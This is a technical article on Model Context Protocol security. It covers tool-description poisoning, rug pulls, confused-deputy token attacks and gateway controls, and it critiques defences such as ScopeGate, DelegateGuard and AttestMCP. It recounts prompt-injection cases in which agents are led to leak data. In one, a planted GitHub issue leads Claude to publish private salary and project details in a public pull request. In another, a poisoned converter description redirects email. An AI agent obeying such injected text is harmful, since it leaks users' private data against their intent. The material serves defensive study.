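Users may also miss hostile text in a description they are shown. In *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, Alfred and Bob (2026) warn that descriptions can contain invisible characters that a model still reads. A host should make such characters visible or reject them. It should also show the schema, which can contain instructions too.

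### Fresh approval and pinned hashes

The specification's rules for tools do not require new approval when a tool changes, so to detect rug pulls, a host has to keep its own record of what the user approved. It can store this record as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original text changes.

1. When the user approves a tool, the host computes a hash of its complete definition, including the name, description, schemas and annotations.
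2. The host stores the hash with the address of the server, or with the command that starts it.
3. Each time the client fetches the tool list, the host computes the hashes again before the model sees any of the text.
4. If a hash differs or a tool is new, the host keeps that definition out of the model's context until somebody has reviewed it.

This is called pinning. Asking users for approval again works best if the host shows exactly what changed, because they will soon stop reading if they see the whole text after every corrected typo.

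The host should hash each tool definition separately. The list of tools can depend on the user's access token, so a single hash for the whole list would make every tool look changed whenever the user gained a permission. Before hashing, the host should put the fields of each definition into a standard order so that a harmless reordering doesn't change the hash.

A matching hash proves only that the text has not changed. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that their scanner records poisoned text as good if the server was already poisoned when it was first approved.

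The hash also does not cover what the tool does. A `tools/call` request contains the tool's name and arguments but no reference to the description, so an operator can change a tool's code without changing its description. Users of a local server can reduce this risk by also pinning the package version, as Invariant Labs advises, but users of a remote server cannot because the operator controls the code.

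### What change notices and cache lifetimes contribute

An MCP server can notify clients that its tool list has changed, and every list now includes a time limit for reusing it. Both features exist mainly to keep clients up to date rather than to defend against rug pulls.

Since the July revision, servers send these notices only to clients that have opened a subscription for them. The notice does not describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for the official Python library, a notice removes the old list from the client's cache, but the developer must open the subscription.

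The `ttlMs` field gives the time limit in milliseconds. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes it as a hint about how long a client can reasonably reuse the list. The tools may still change before the limit expires.

Suppose the client fetches the converter's tool list at 9:00 with a cache limit of five minutes, and the server changes the description at 9:02. An honest server sends a notice that makes a subscribed client treat its copy as out of date immediately, but a malicious server sends none. The client may then keep using the old, harmless text until 9:05 and fetch the poisoned version the next time it needs the list. Unless the host compares hashes at that point and detects the change, the new text enters the model's context unnoticed.

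Caching can therefore delay a rug pull by a few minutes, but the server sets the delay and can reduce it to zero. The host still has to compare hashes on every fetch, whether or not it has received a notice.

Caching can also prolong an attack. A server can mark its tool list as `public`, which lets a shared gateway store the list and serve it to other users. If an attacker compromises an honest server and poisons a public list, the gateway may keep serving the poisoned copy after the operator has repaired the server. The operator should therefore clear shared caches as part of the repair.

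### Signed definitions

A developer signs the tool's definition with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, and it hasn't changed since, even if it passed through a gateway between the server and the client.

With signatures, a company could accept updated descriptions from publishers it trusts without reviewing each one. When a developer changes a description, its hash no longer matches the pinned hash, but the developer can sign the new version. Accepting updates this way gives no protection against rug pulls by those same publishers, so a cautious host would check both the signature and the hash.

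The converter's malicious developer can sign the false rule about email, and the signature will be valid. Signatures make it easier to identify the publisher afterwards and to block everything else from that source. They are most useful against impostors and tampering, provided the host can reliably learn which key belongs to whom.

Huang and colleagues recommend signed definitions and point to ETDI, a 2025 proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler that adds OAuth-based protection to tool definitions. ETDI is meant to stop rug pulls and tools that imitate other tools.

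### Scanning for suspicious text

A scanner can check tool descriptions before the model reads them, looking for known patterns such as references to credential files or orders to hide something from the user. Huang and colleagues recommend that all clients adopt basic scanning soon, but the words they suggest looking for include "read" and "password". Any file server has a tool that reads files, so a scanner that relied on such words would constantly raise false alarms.

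Alfred and Bob, who published their scanner on the site of the firm Workloft, found that avoiding false alarms was the hard part, because honest descriptions also give the model instructions, for example to use a tool proactively. Their scanner caught all 20 poisoned tools they had planted and raised no alarms on 42 real ones. Because these samples are small, the scanner could still plausibly miss up to about 14% of similar attacks and wrongly flag up to about 7% of similar tools. Attackers would also try other kinds of attack, and the developers admit that hostile text in plain language could get through.

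A host can instead ask the model to be careful. Zong and colleagues added a safety warning to each user request, and the overall attack success rate fell only from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The warning helped against some attacks, including credential theft, where the success rate fell by 21 percentage points. But the rate rose by 9 points for attacks that used tools with names similar to trusted ones. A warning is easy to add, but a host should not rely on it.

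MCPTox (Wang et al.) also suggests checking the model's proposed call against the user's request. In the converter example, the call names a stranger instead of the colleague the user named. This check doesn't depend on recognizing hostile wording in the description, but it can fail when the user's request doesn't specify the recipient.

### Keeping servers apart

Shadowing works because the host puts descriptions from different servers into one context. The converter's description cannot change the recipient if it is absent from the context when the model writes the email. A host can keep the description out by loading only the servers a task needs, or by running an untrusted server's tools in a separate context with its own model instance. Invariant Labs similarly recommends stricter limits on how data moves between servers.

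Sandboxing the converter would not have the same effect. A sandbox could stop the converter's program from reading files, but in this attack the program only returns a description, and the mail server does the harm with its own legitimate access.

Separate contexts make tasks that need both servers harder, such as converting a list of expenses and then emailing the total. If the host copies the converter's full reply into the context that handles email, it can copy hostile text too. The host can avoid this by checking that the converted amount is a number and passing on only that.

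## Confused deputies: borrowed authority and access tokens

In the currency converter attack, a stranger with no right to the meeting minutes obtained them through the user's mail token. MCP's token rules protect well against one form of this problem, in which a server misidentifies the client it is acting for. They protect much less when a model chooses the wrong action and has a valid token for it.

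### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from a "nearly true story" that Norm Hardy (1988) told in *The Confused Deputy*. In the 1970s, customers of the company Tymshare shared its computers. They could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare allowed it to write to any file in that directory.

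The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

Hardy could not find a satisfactory check to add to the compiler. Blocking writes to every file in SYSX would have stopped people who had a right to write there, and blocking writes only to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. That would have saved the billing file, but some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and not all of that authority concerned files.

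His answer was to make each request carry the authority it uses. The customer would hand the compiler a reference to the output file that included the right to write to it. In computer security, such a reference is called a capability. The compiler would hold a separate capability for the statistics file. A customer who could not write to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over.

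*Confused Deputy*, a discussion on a developer forum, reduces the problem to two conditions. A file's name does not carry the authority to open it, and the system silently uses the program's own permission instead. Both conditions are common in MCP, where a tool call usually names a file, record or repository in plain text and the server opens it with whatever credentials it has.

### Consent given to one client and used by another

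MCP's official guidance applies the term "confused deputy" to proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to another company's service, such as an online calendar. Users grant access through OAuth. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client asks for access, an authorization server asks the user to approve and issues a token, and the MCP server accepts the token. After the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser to the client's redirect address with a short code. The client exchanges the code for the token, so the token does not pass through the browser.

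A proxy requires two such logins, because the client needs a token for the proxy and the proxy needs its own token for the calendar. The proxy uses the same client ID for every client, so the calendar's authorization server can't distinguish between them. Once the user has approved the proxy, the authorization server may set a cookie in the browser and skip its consent page next time.

A malicious client can exploit that cookie, according to the Model Context Protocol guidance. The client registers with the proxy and gets the user to open a link that starts a login. The calendar's authorization server recognizes the proxy and the cookie, so it doesn't ask the user for approval. The proxy then sends a code to the malicious client, which can now use the calendar as that user, even though the user had approved a different client.

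The calendar's authorization server could show its consent page at every login, but the page would still name only the proxy. The proxy can identify the client that started the login, so it has to prevent the attack. It MUST keep a record of the clients each user has approved and check it before forwarding the user to the calendar. If the user hasn't approved the client, the proxy MUST show its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions requested and the redirect address. The address is the most useful of the three, because a malicious client can choose a familiar name.

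The consent page works only if the proxy does two things correctly. The proxy MUST compare the redirect address character by character with the one the client registered, since a looser match could send the code elsewhere. It must also wait for the user to approve the client before setting the cookie that ties the rest of the login to that approval. If it sets the cookie earlier, an attacker can bypass the page.

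The problem is older than the July revision. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) already warned about proxy servers in June 2025.

### Tokens made out to one recipient

A token should work only at the server the user approved it for. When a client requests a token, it MUST name the intended MCP server in a `resource` parameter. The authorization server can then record that server as the token's audience. The MCP server MUST check that each token was issued for it and reject any that was not.

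The client has to send the parameter even if the authorization server ignores it. If the authorization server does ignore it, the token may not identify its audience, and the MCP server has to check another way that the token is meant for it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* accordingly describes the benefit as available when the authorization server supports the feature.

An MCP server also MUST NOT pass a client's token to another service, a practice known as token passthrough. The proxy must log in to the calendar as a client and use a separate token there. If it relayed the client's token, its requests could appear under someone else's identity in the calendar's logs, and anyone who stole a calendar token could use it through the proxy. Clients could also avoid limits that the proxy is supposed to apply, such as a cap on requests.

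Three parties can each block passthrough. The client MUST NOT send the proxy any token that the proxy's own authorization server did not issue. The proxy MUST reject a token meant for the calendar. The calendar can reject a token meant for the proxy, but MCP cannot require this. The client flaw that Yang and colleagues reported in the Python kit removed the client's safeguard, so users depended on the proxy and the calendar to reject misdirected tokens.

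Audience-bound tokens have been mandatory since mid-2025, as *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* points out. Audience checks were therefore not new in the July revision, although *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) lists them among that revision's security consequences.

### Checking which server answered the login

The July revision added a check on the authorization server. A host may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker could control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the client receives a code from an honest authorization server but sends it to the attacker's server for exchange. The attacker can then redeem the code at the honest server.

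An Internet standard, RFC 9207, counters this by having the authorization server identify itself in the reply that carries the code. MCP applies it as follows:

1. Before opening the browser, the client records the identifier of the authorization server it has chosen, known as the issuer.
2. The authorization server puts its own identifier in the reply, in a field named `iss`.
3. The client compares the two. If they differ in any character, it MUST NOT send the code anywhere.

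If the field is missing, the client rejects the reply only when the authorization server has announced that it always includes the field. Authorization servers SHOULD include it but are not required to, so a client can follow every rule and still have no protection when an honest server omits it. The maintainers expect to change this SHOULD to a MUST in a future revision.

Existing safeguards did not cover the attack. With PKCE, the client creates a secret at the start of the login and presents it with the code, so a thief who has only the code cannot use it. In a mix-up attack, however, the client sends both the code and the secret to the attacker. The `resource` parameter does not help if the attacker's server intercepts the request before it reaches the honest server.

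The revision also clarified how clients store the credentials they receive at registration. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, a client MUST store them under the issuer that granted them and MUST NOT use them with another issuer. If an MCP server moves to a new authorization server, a client with such credentials has to register again.

### From dynamic registration to metadata documents

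Before a client can start a login, the authorization server needs the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. MCP clients often connect to servers whose developers have never heard of them, so earlier revisions of the specification relied on dynamic registration, in which the client registers automatically and receives a new ID. The maintainers deprecated this method in July 2026 in favour of client ID metadata documents, though it remains available for older authorization servers.

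Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the client's ID is now a web address where its developer publishes a short document:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Editor",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the document and MUST check that the `client_id` matches the address exactly and that the redirect address in the login request is on the list. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for the method, trust then comes from the client's domain. An authorization server can accept only known domains, or accept any domain and show it to the user.

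The switch began before July. The November 2025 revision specified that clients and authorization servers SHOULD support metadata documents, and the proposal had reduced dynamic registration to a MAY. The July revision formally deprecated dynamic registration.

A metadata document proves who controls a domain, but many hosts run on the user's machine and receive the authorization code at a `localhost` address. Another program on the same machine could present the genuine editor's document and listen at such an address, and the consent page would show the editor's real name. Authorization servers MUST show the hostname of the redirect address and SHOULD add a warning when it is `localhost`, but the warning cannot identify which local program is listening.

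Metadata documents do not remove the need for per-client consent at a proxy either. The calendar's authorization server receives the same proxy ID however the clients behind the proxy registered, so the attack does not depend on dynamic registration, even though the official description mentions it.

### Scopes that start narrow and grow

A scope is a named permission in a token, such as `files:read`. When a client first connects without a token, the server SHOULD reply with the required scopes, and the client should request only those. If a later call needs more, the server SHOULD refuse it and name the missing scope. The client can then ask the user for a new token.

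If the file server from the earlier examples ran remotely, a client could read the minutes with `files:read`, but its first attempt to delete a draft would fail with an error naming `files:write`. The user would then see a request for write access when the model tried to delete the draft, which would make an unexpected deletion easier to notice.

If the server does not name any scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. According to the guidance, this is because a general-purpose client cannot judge which scopes it needs, and servers should keep the list short. A server that lists all its scopes will therefore receive tokens that grant all of them.

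The other problem is that scopes accumulate. When a client requests a new permission, it SHOULD also request all its earlier ones again so that it does not lose them. The procedure has no step for giving up a permission after the task is finished. If a user approves one deletion on Monday, the client may still be able to delete files on Friday, unless the token has expired or the authorization server grants less than the client requested.

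### A planted issue on GitHub

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed how a model can become a confused deputy even when nobody has stolen or misdirected a token. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server, using a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones.

Anyone on GitHub can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers opened one containing injected instructions, then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the private repositories and put details from them into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. The details included the names of private projects, the account owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

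The server's code had no flaw and its tool descriptions were accurate, so defences against tool poisoning would not have applied. Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "always allow". DevClass reported in *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* that developers who check each action carefully can avoid the problem. The approval prompt for the pull request would have been the best chance to catch the leak, since it could show the text about to become public.

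Invariant Labs described one successful demonstration, which shows that a leading model of the time could fail in this way, but gave no success rate.

### Why every token check can pass

Suppose GitHub's server and the client had followed every rule on tokens described above.

| Question | Who checks | Answer in the GitHub case |
|---|---|---|
| Has the user approved this client? | The authorization server, or the proxy if there is one | Yes |
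| Did the expected authorization server answer the login? | The client | Yes |
| Is the token meant for this server? | The server | Yes |
| Does it cover reading private repositories? | The server | Yes |
| Does it cover opening a pull request? | The server | Yes |
| Did the user want private details in a public pull request? | Nobody | No |

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server reached the private repositories because it works through the user's account. A token identifies the person who granted access and the software that received it, but not who wrote the sentence that led the model to make a particular call. The model cannot reliably identify the writer either.

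*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one where the agent has permission to access a resource but the user does not. Formally, (user, resource) ∉ **R** but (agent, resource) ∈ **R**, where **R** is the set of permitted pairs. For example, an employee might ask a company's assistant for everyone's salaries, which the assistant can read and the employee cannot. A server can prevent this by applying the employee's own permissions to the request, rather than only comparing them with the agent's.

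In the GitHub case, the user was allowed to read the private repositories, so the definition does not cover it. The person who wrote the issue did not have permission, but never logged in to the MCP server. Every request came from the user's own client, so no access rule could have blocked that person.

State handles, which identify data that a server keeps between calls, raise the same difficulty. Kale warns that injected text can plant or expose a handle, and calls such a handle a valid credential. The handle is valid in an attacker's hands only if the server does not check who is presenting it. But the check will still pass if injected text leads the user's own model to use one of the user's handles.

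### From an issue to an unauthorized release

A later case began in a similar way and ended with an unauthorized software release. In December 2025, the makers of the coding agent Cline set up an automated workflow in which Claude sorted the issues people opened in Cline's GitHub repository. It shared a cache of reusable files with the workflow that published new versions each night. According to Willison, a prompt injection in an issue could therefore plant files that the release workflow would load, and those files could steal its publishing credentials.

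According to a timeline by the security company Snyk, Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, and Cline fixed the workflow within 30 minutes of publication. Cline then replaced its credentials twice but failed to revoke one token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without the user's consent.

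The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the unknown person reportedly obtained the credentials through the prompt injection and the cache. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious, revoked the token the same day, and found no evidence that user data had leaked.

These accounts don't involve MCP's token rules, but the failure has the same structure. npm received a recognized publisher's valid token and had no reason to refuse it. Cline could have stopped the attack earlier by giving the two workflows separate caches, since sorting issues requires no access to the release process. A short-lived token would probably have helped too. If the thief obtained the token through the workflow that Cline fixed on 9 February, it was at least eight days old when somebody used it.

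### What a narrower token still limits

Narrow tokens limit the harm when a model follows a bad request, but they can't be used to distinguish bad requests from good ones. In the GitHub case, the outcome would have depended on what the token covered.

| Token covers | What the injected issue could achieve |
|---|---|
| All repositories, reading and writing | Private details reach a public pull request |
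| All repositories, reading only | Private details enter the model's context, and another server's tool could still send them out |
| The public repository only, reading and writing | Unwanted changes to the public repository, but no private details |
| The public repository only, reading only | A misleading answer to the user |

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. GitHub's server provided all three. A token limited to the public repository removes access to private data. A read-only token removes one way to communicate externally, which is enough only if the host has no other.

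Invariant Labs agrees that agents should reach only the repositories they need, but considers ordinary token permissions too rigid. It recommends having a separate program enforce rules while the agent works, and its own product does this. In its example, once the agent has used one repository, the program blocks calls to any other for the rest of the session. This rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it would also block legitimate work across two repositories. The example also covers only GitHub's tools, so the agent could still send the data out through a mail server.

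### Checking the values in each call

Agent software often decides which tools a model may use and then accepts whatever arguments the model supplies. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three could restrict the list of tools, but none checked by default whether a call was allowed with the arguments supplied, such as the account that would receive a payment. Developers can add this check themselves, so products built with these toolkits may still have one.

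This is the same difference Hardy described. If a merchant's agent has a tool for changing the account that receives payouts, a schema can confirm that the new account number is well formed, but not that the merchant owns the account. Mellafe Zuvic's program ScopeGate compares such values with a list the operator has written in advance, caps payment amounts, and refuses anything the operator has not allowed.

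In one test, an AI attacker saw ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorized calls. A separate, fixed set of 48 attempts exposed a bug in an early version, which accepted a payment amount that was not a number. ScopeGate later blocked all 48.

This works well when an operator knows the acceptable values beforehand, as with payout accounts. It is harder to apply to email, where people often write to someone new. ScopeGate also requires that the model be unable to edit the list. If the model could add accounts, it could approve its own payments, and injected text that changed a payment could also change the list.

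### When the model may choose among several authorities

Hardy's design would have prevented the GitHub leak if the user had given the model a reference only to the public repository. The model could still have written a private repository's name into a call, but the name alone would not have given it access.

The comparison with the compiler fails when the model needs both. Hardy's compiler was correctly written to use the customer's authority for the debugging file and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for each. A model that has read a hostile instruction can specify the authority exactly and still choose the wrong one. Capabilities therefore help by limiting the model's options, but they cannot correct its choice.

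Recent proposals, including *AgentCap* (2026), apply capabilities to agents. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, tested a design for agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. Each agent holds a grant:

G = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩

A grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform, where it may send data, how much further it may delegate, and whether somebody has revoked the grant. A program outside the model checks every action against the grant. An agent can pass on a smaller grant but never a larger one, and revoking a grant cancels every grant derived from it. For example, an agent that formats the summary of a contract may send text only to the user. If the contract contains an instruction to send its clauses elsewhere, the program blocks the transfer.

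Two small open models attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases with injected instructions. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt, as it was bound to, because each action lay outside the grant. In a more realistic test, the agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in nine of 45 with it. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read.

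Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that checks of this kind cannot rule out such leaks. Suppose a check covers everything in the grant but not the content of a message, and the agent may post comments in public. If a harmless comment and one that contains a secret carry the same data label, the check gives the same result for both, so allowing the harmless comment also allows the secret.

If software outside the agent labels everything from a private repository, and the grant forbids sending data with that label to a public page, the check can tell the two comments apart. The prototype relied on the agent to declare its own labels, so a compromised agent could leave the label off. Even reliable labels do not help when the task requires putting private material in a public place. If the user asks the model to fix a public bug with code from a private repository, the grant has to permit that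 flow, and the salary could then be posted too if it has the same label.

Filtering the content fills this gap but can also block legitimate work. In the same study, a filter that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all the leaks. It also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks had to deliver confidential material to the user or an internal record.

The remaining difficulty is writing the grant. The request "Look at the open issues" implies read access to one repository and a reply to the user, but somebody has to turn it into those limits before the model reads any issues. DelegateGuard uses templates for known tasks and does not interpret free text. When the researchers added a single external destination to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the program that checked the actions worked as before.

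## Gateways, signed declarations and the placement of defences

ScopeGate and DelegateGuard check a model's actions with software outside the model. A company can run similar checks in a gateway between its employees' clients and the servers they use. One set of rules then applies to every host whose traffic passes through the gateway, including hosts with poor permission prompts. But the rules can only use information available to the gateway.

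### Blocking a tool by name

Suppose a company lets agents read documents on a remote file server but never delete them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a client has to copy parts of each request into HTTP headers, the labelled lines that come before the body of a web request. Besides a header for the protocol version, a call to the deletion tool includes these two:

```http
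Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: delete_files
```

Every request needs `Mcp-Method`. A request to call a tool, read a resource or fetch a prompt template also needs `Mcp-Name`, which holds the name of the tool or template, or the address of the resource. The gateway compares these values with its rules and refuses any forbidden call before it reaches the server. Two servers can each have a tool called `delete_files`, so a rule should also specify the server.

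Before the July revision, a gateway had to search the whole request body for the tool's name. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, reports that this usually kept companies from writing rules based on tool names. The gateway still has to decrypt the traffic to read the headers, because HTTPS encrypts them along with the body. The headers also exist only over HTTP, and calls to a local server don't pass through a network gateway.

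### When the header and the body disagree

A faulty or malicious client could write `read_file` in the header and `delete_files` in the body. A gateway that reads only headers would let the request through, and a server that acted on the body would delete the files. Servers MUST therefore compare the two and reject any mismatch with error `-32020`. SEP-2243, the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers, applies the same requirement to gateways that read the body.

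The protocol layer can enforce this rule, since the server only has to compare two pieces of text. But a gateway that reads only headers relies on the server to make the comparison. If the server skips it, the company's ban on deletion depends on every client filling in its headers accurately.

Servers that follow older revisions don't make the comparison. The specification therefore recommends that a gateway whose rules depend on the headers reject requests with an older version number or none. As an alternative, Körbächer suggests sending older traffic to a gateway that inspects the body. The guide's illustrative configuration checks the version only for calls marked as European. Its catch-all route has no check, so anyone adapting the configuration should add one there.

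The gateway also has to decode some names before comparing them. Headers can safely hold only a limited set of characters, so a client encodes a name such as "São Paulo" in Base64, and a rule that looks for the plain text would miss the encoded name. A list of permitted values is safer here than a list of forbidden ones, because the gateway then refuses any name it doesn't recognize.

### Rules about arguments

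A server can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers. In the specification's example, a database tool marks its `region` argument for copying, and the client adds a header such as `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`. A gateway could then ban a tool in one region or limit how often each customer's agents call it.

Only the server's developer can choose which arguments appear in headers, and each must be a single piece of text, a whole number or a yes/no value. The `delete_files` tool takes a list of paths, so its developer cannot expose them in headers. To permit deletion only in a `drafts` folder, a gateway must read the request body.

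Developers SHOULD NOT expose passwords, tokens or personal data in these headers, because gateways and logs would then hold copies. This advice is sensible, but it excludes some of the tool arguments that are most useful for detecting attacks. In the currency converter attack, the only visible sign of the attack was the recipient's email address, which is personal data.

A header that matches the body can still contain a bad value, because the model may have chosen the argument after reading injected text. SEP-2243 therefore says that servers and gateways MUST NOT trust header values for security-sensitive decisions. If a call names a customer account, for example, a separate check must confirm that the user has access to that account.

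### What a gateway cannot infer

If a user asks an agent to email the meeting minutes to a colleague, the headers contain `tools/call` and the name of the mail tool. The headers are the same if a hidden instruction has replaced the colleague's address with an attacker's. A gateway that opens the body can read the address, but it cannot check which recipient the user wanted because the user's original request stays in the host. The gateway could allow only company addresses, which would stop this attack but also stop employees from emailing customers through the agent.

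Header rules also do not stop poisoned descriptions, because the rules apply to requests and the descriptions arrive in the reply to `tools/list`. Blocking calls to the currency converter would not have protected the minutes, since the model never called it. The gateway would have had to remove the converter from the list of tools or refuse all traffic to its server.

Header rules therefore work best for tools that nobody in the company should use, whatever the purpose.

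### What AttestMCP would add

A gateway can block a server the company distrusts, but MCP has no standard way to prove what a server should be allowed to offer. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, lists the lack of signed tool definitions and other integrity checks among the protocol's weaknesses. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the July revision added no such checks.

In January 2026, Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot proposed an extension called AttestMCP in *Breaking the Protocol*. It has four main parts:

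- An outside authority signs a certificate that lists the features a server may declare.
- Each message carries a check value made with a secret key, along with a timestamp and a number that nobody may reuse. The receiver can detect altered or repeated messages.
- Each sampling request carries a label showing which server sent it.
- The user must agree before data from one server goes to another.

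The makers of hosts, such as Anthropic and Cursor, would issue the certificates and recognize one another's. A company would have to prove control of its web domain, and an open-source developer would have to prove control of a package-registry account. In an emergency, the issuers would have to withdraw a stolen certificate within four hours, which Maloyan and Namiot admit would be a burden for a community that relies on volunteers.

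Users need a way to check where servers come from. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% contained instructions to run code straight from GitHub without checking its integrity. A certificate would make it harder to pass off a server as someone else's, but it would help less against a server with a confusingly similar name, because its developer could get a genuine certificate for that name.

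The certificate would not limit a server's authority. The paper's example, for a file server, lists the declared capabilities `resources` and `tools`, but not which folders the server may open or whether its tools may delete anything. A malicious currency converter needs only `tools`, which any honest converter would also have. The check value would not expose it either, because the converter would send a valid value with its false rule about email.

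### What happened in 847 scenarios

Maloyan and Namiot tested the proposal on 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 710 from two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote the other 137 for sampling and for attacks across servers. The tests used servers for files, code repositories, databases and the messaging service Slack, plus one purpose-built hostile server. For comparison, they connected equivalent tools directly to the models, without MCP.

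| Attack | Direct connection | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in a document or other resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack across servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The fall from 52.8% to 12.4% is the paper's main result, but the two figures are inconsistent. Each overall rate should be a weighted average of the four rows above it, and no single set of weights produces both. If 52.8% is right, the rate with AttestMCP must be at least 13.8%. The error is small compared with the fall, but the calculations probably need rechecking.

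The paper's claim that MCP itself makes attacks more successful has less support. Maloyan and Namiot say they kept the tools, hostile text and prompts the same in both conditions, and they attribute the gap to MCP's lack of isolation between servers. But a direct connection also puts every tool's output into one context unless a developer separates it, and they do not say that they did. Because the mechanism is unclear, the gap could instead come from differences in how the two test systems presented text to the model.

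The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024 and since superseded, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The comparison between defended and undefended systems may be a better guide because both used the same models, but newer models might not show the same gap.

### The cost of keeping servers apart

Isolation between servers can block useful work as well as attacks. In the paper's example, an agent reads a configuration file through one server and then uses it to query a database through another. Strict isolation would make that impossible. Maloyan and Namiot measured three settings:

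| Data flow between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user roughly halved the attacks but caused about seven tasks in every hundred to fail. Forbidding the flow stopped far more attacks, but agents then failed about a third of the tasks they had previously completed. A company might accept that for an agent that handles payroll, but probably not for a general assistant, whose main purpose is often to combine information from several places.

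AttestMCP is supposed to ask for the user's consent by default. Attacks across servers succeeded against it 8.7% of the time, which is the rate measured under strict isolation, not the 31.7% measured under user consent. Either the other parts of the defence happened to lower the rate by exactly that difference, or the main test used strict isolation. If it used strict isolation, the low attack rate would come with 61.8% task completion, and the paper's claim to preserve 87.4% would not apply. Replacing 8.7% with 31.7% would raise the simple average of the four attack success rates with the defence in place from about 13% to about 19%.

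The middle setting may also perform worse in practice than in the paper, because its results assume that users review each request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may get used to clicking "Allow", as some users do with permission prompts.

A host that asks for consent also needs to detect data flows. Software can match the text if the model copies a paragraph from a private file into an email, but there may be nothing to match if the model summarizes it. The host could treat every call as a flow once the context contains another server's data, but it would then prompt the user during most tasks that involve two servers. It could reduce the number of prompts by remembering limited approvals, as ConLeash does. An approval might cover sending files from one project folder to one colleague.

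The attack success rate also rose with the number of servers, from 58.4% with one hostile server among two to 78.3% with one among five. An instruction telling the model never to pass data between servers without confirmation only lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%. Disconnecting unneeded servers does not reduce task completion, so it is a sensible step before adding prompts or strict isolation.

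### Sampling and the three hosts

The paper mistakenly treats sampling, a client capability, as one that the server declares. Its example of a server's declaration includes `sampling`, and it warns that a server which declared only `resources` could later send sampling requests. Sampling has been a client capability in every revision since November 2024, as modelcontextprotocol.info shows from the official schemas. A client that has not declared sampling can refuse such requests, whatever the server declares.

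The warning had some basis in the first revision, but the maintainers had made the ban on undeclared features mandatory by June 2025, seven months before the paper. Maloyan and Namiot say they analysed "v1.0" of the specification, from December 2024, but MCP has no version by that name. The closest is the November 2024 revision, and three more had followed by the time they published.

They also examined Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and reported that none marked messages that came from sampling. These hosts probably had no such messages to mark, since Model Context Protocol's community-maintained list of clients showed none of the three supporting sampling in May 2026. The list could be incomplete and is a few months newer than the paper, but Azzam also reported in September 2025 that Claude lacked the feature, and Cursor's documentation did not mention it in October 2026.

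The 67.2% success rate for sampling attacks therefore probably describes the researchers' own test client. Like Unit 42's demonstrations on a real coding assistant, it shows what can happen when a host accepts sampling requests without review, but it is not evidence that users of these three products were at risk. The case for origin labels is weaker still now that the maintainers have deprecated sampling, because elicitation, which remains, already requires the client to show which server sent the request.

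### Which part of the defence worked?

Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP only as a whole, so their results do not show how much each part contributed, though the design of the tests gives some clues.

| Part of AttestMCP | What it could have stopped in the tests | Do servers have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | A hostile server without one, if the client rejected unsigned servers | Yes |
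| Message authentication | Probably little, since the attackers controlled a server or a document, not the network | Yes |
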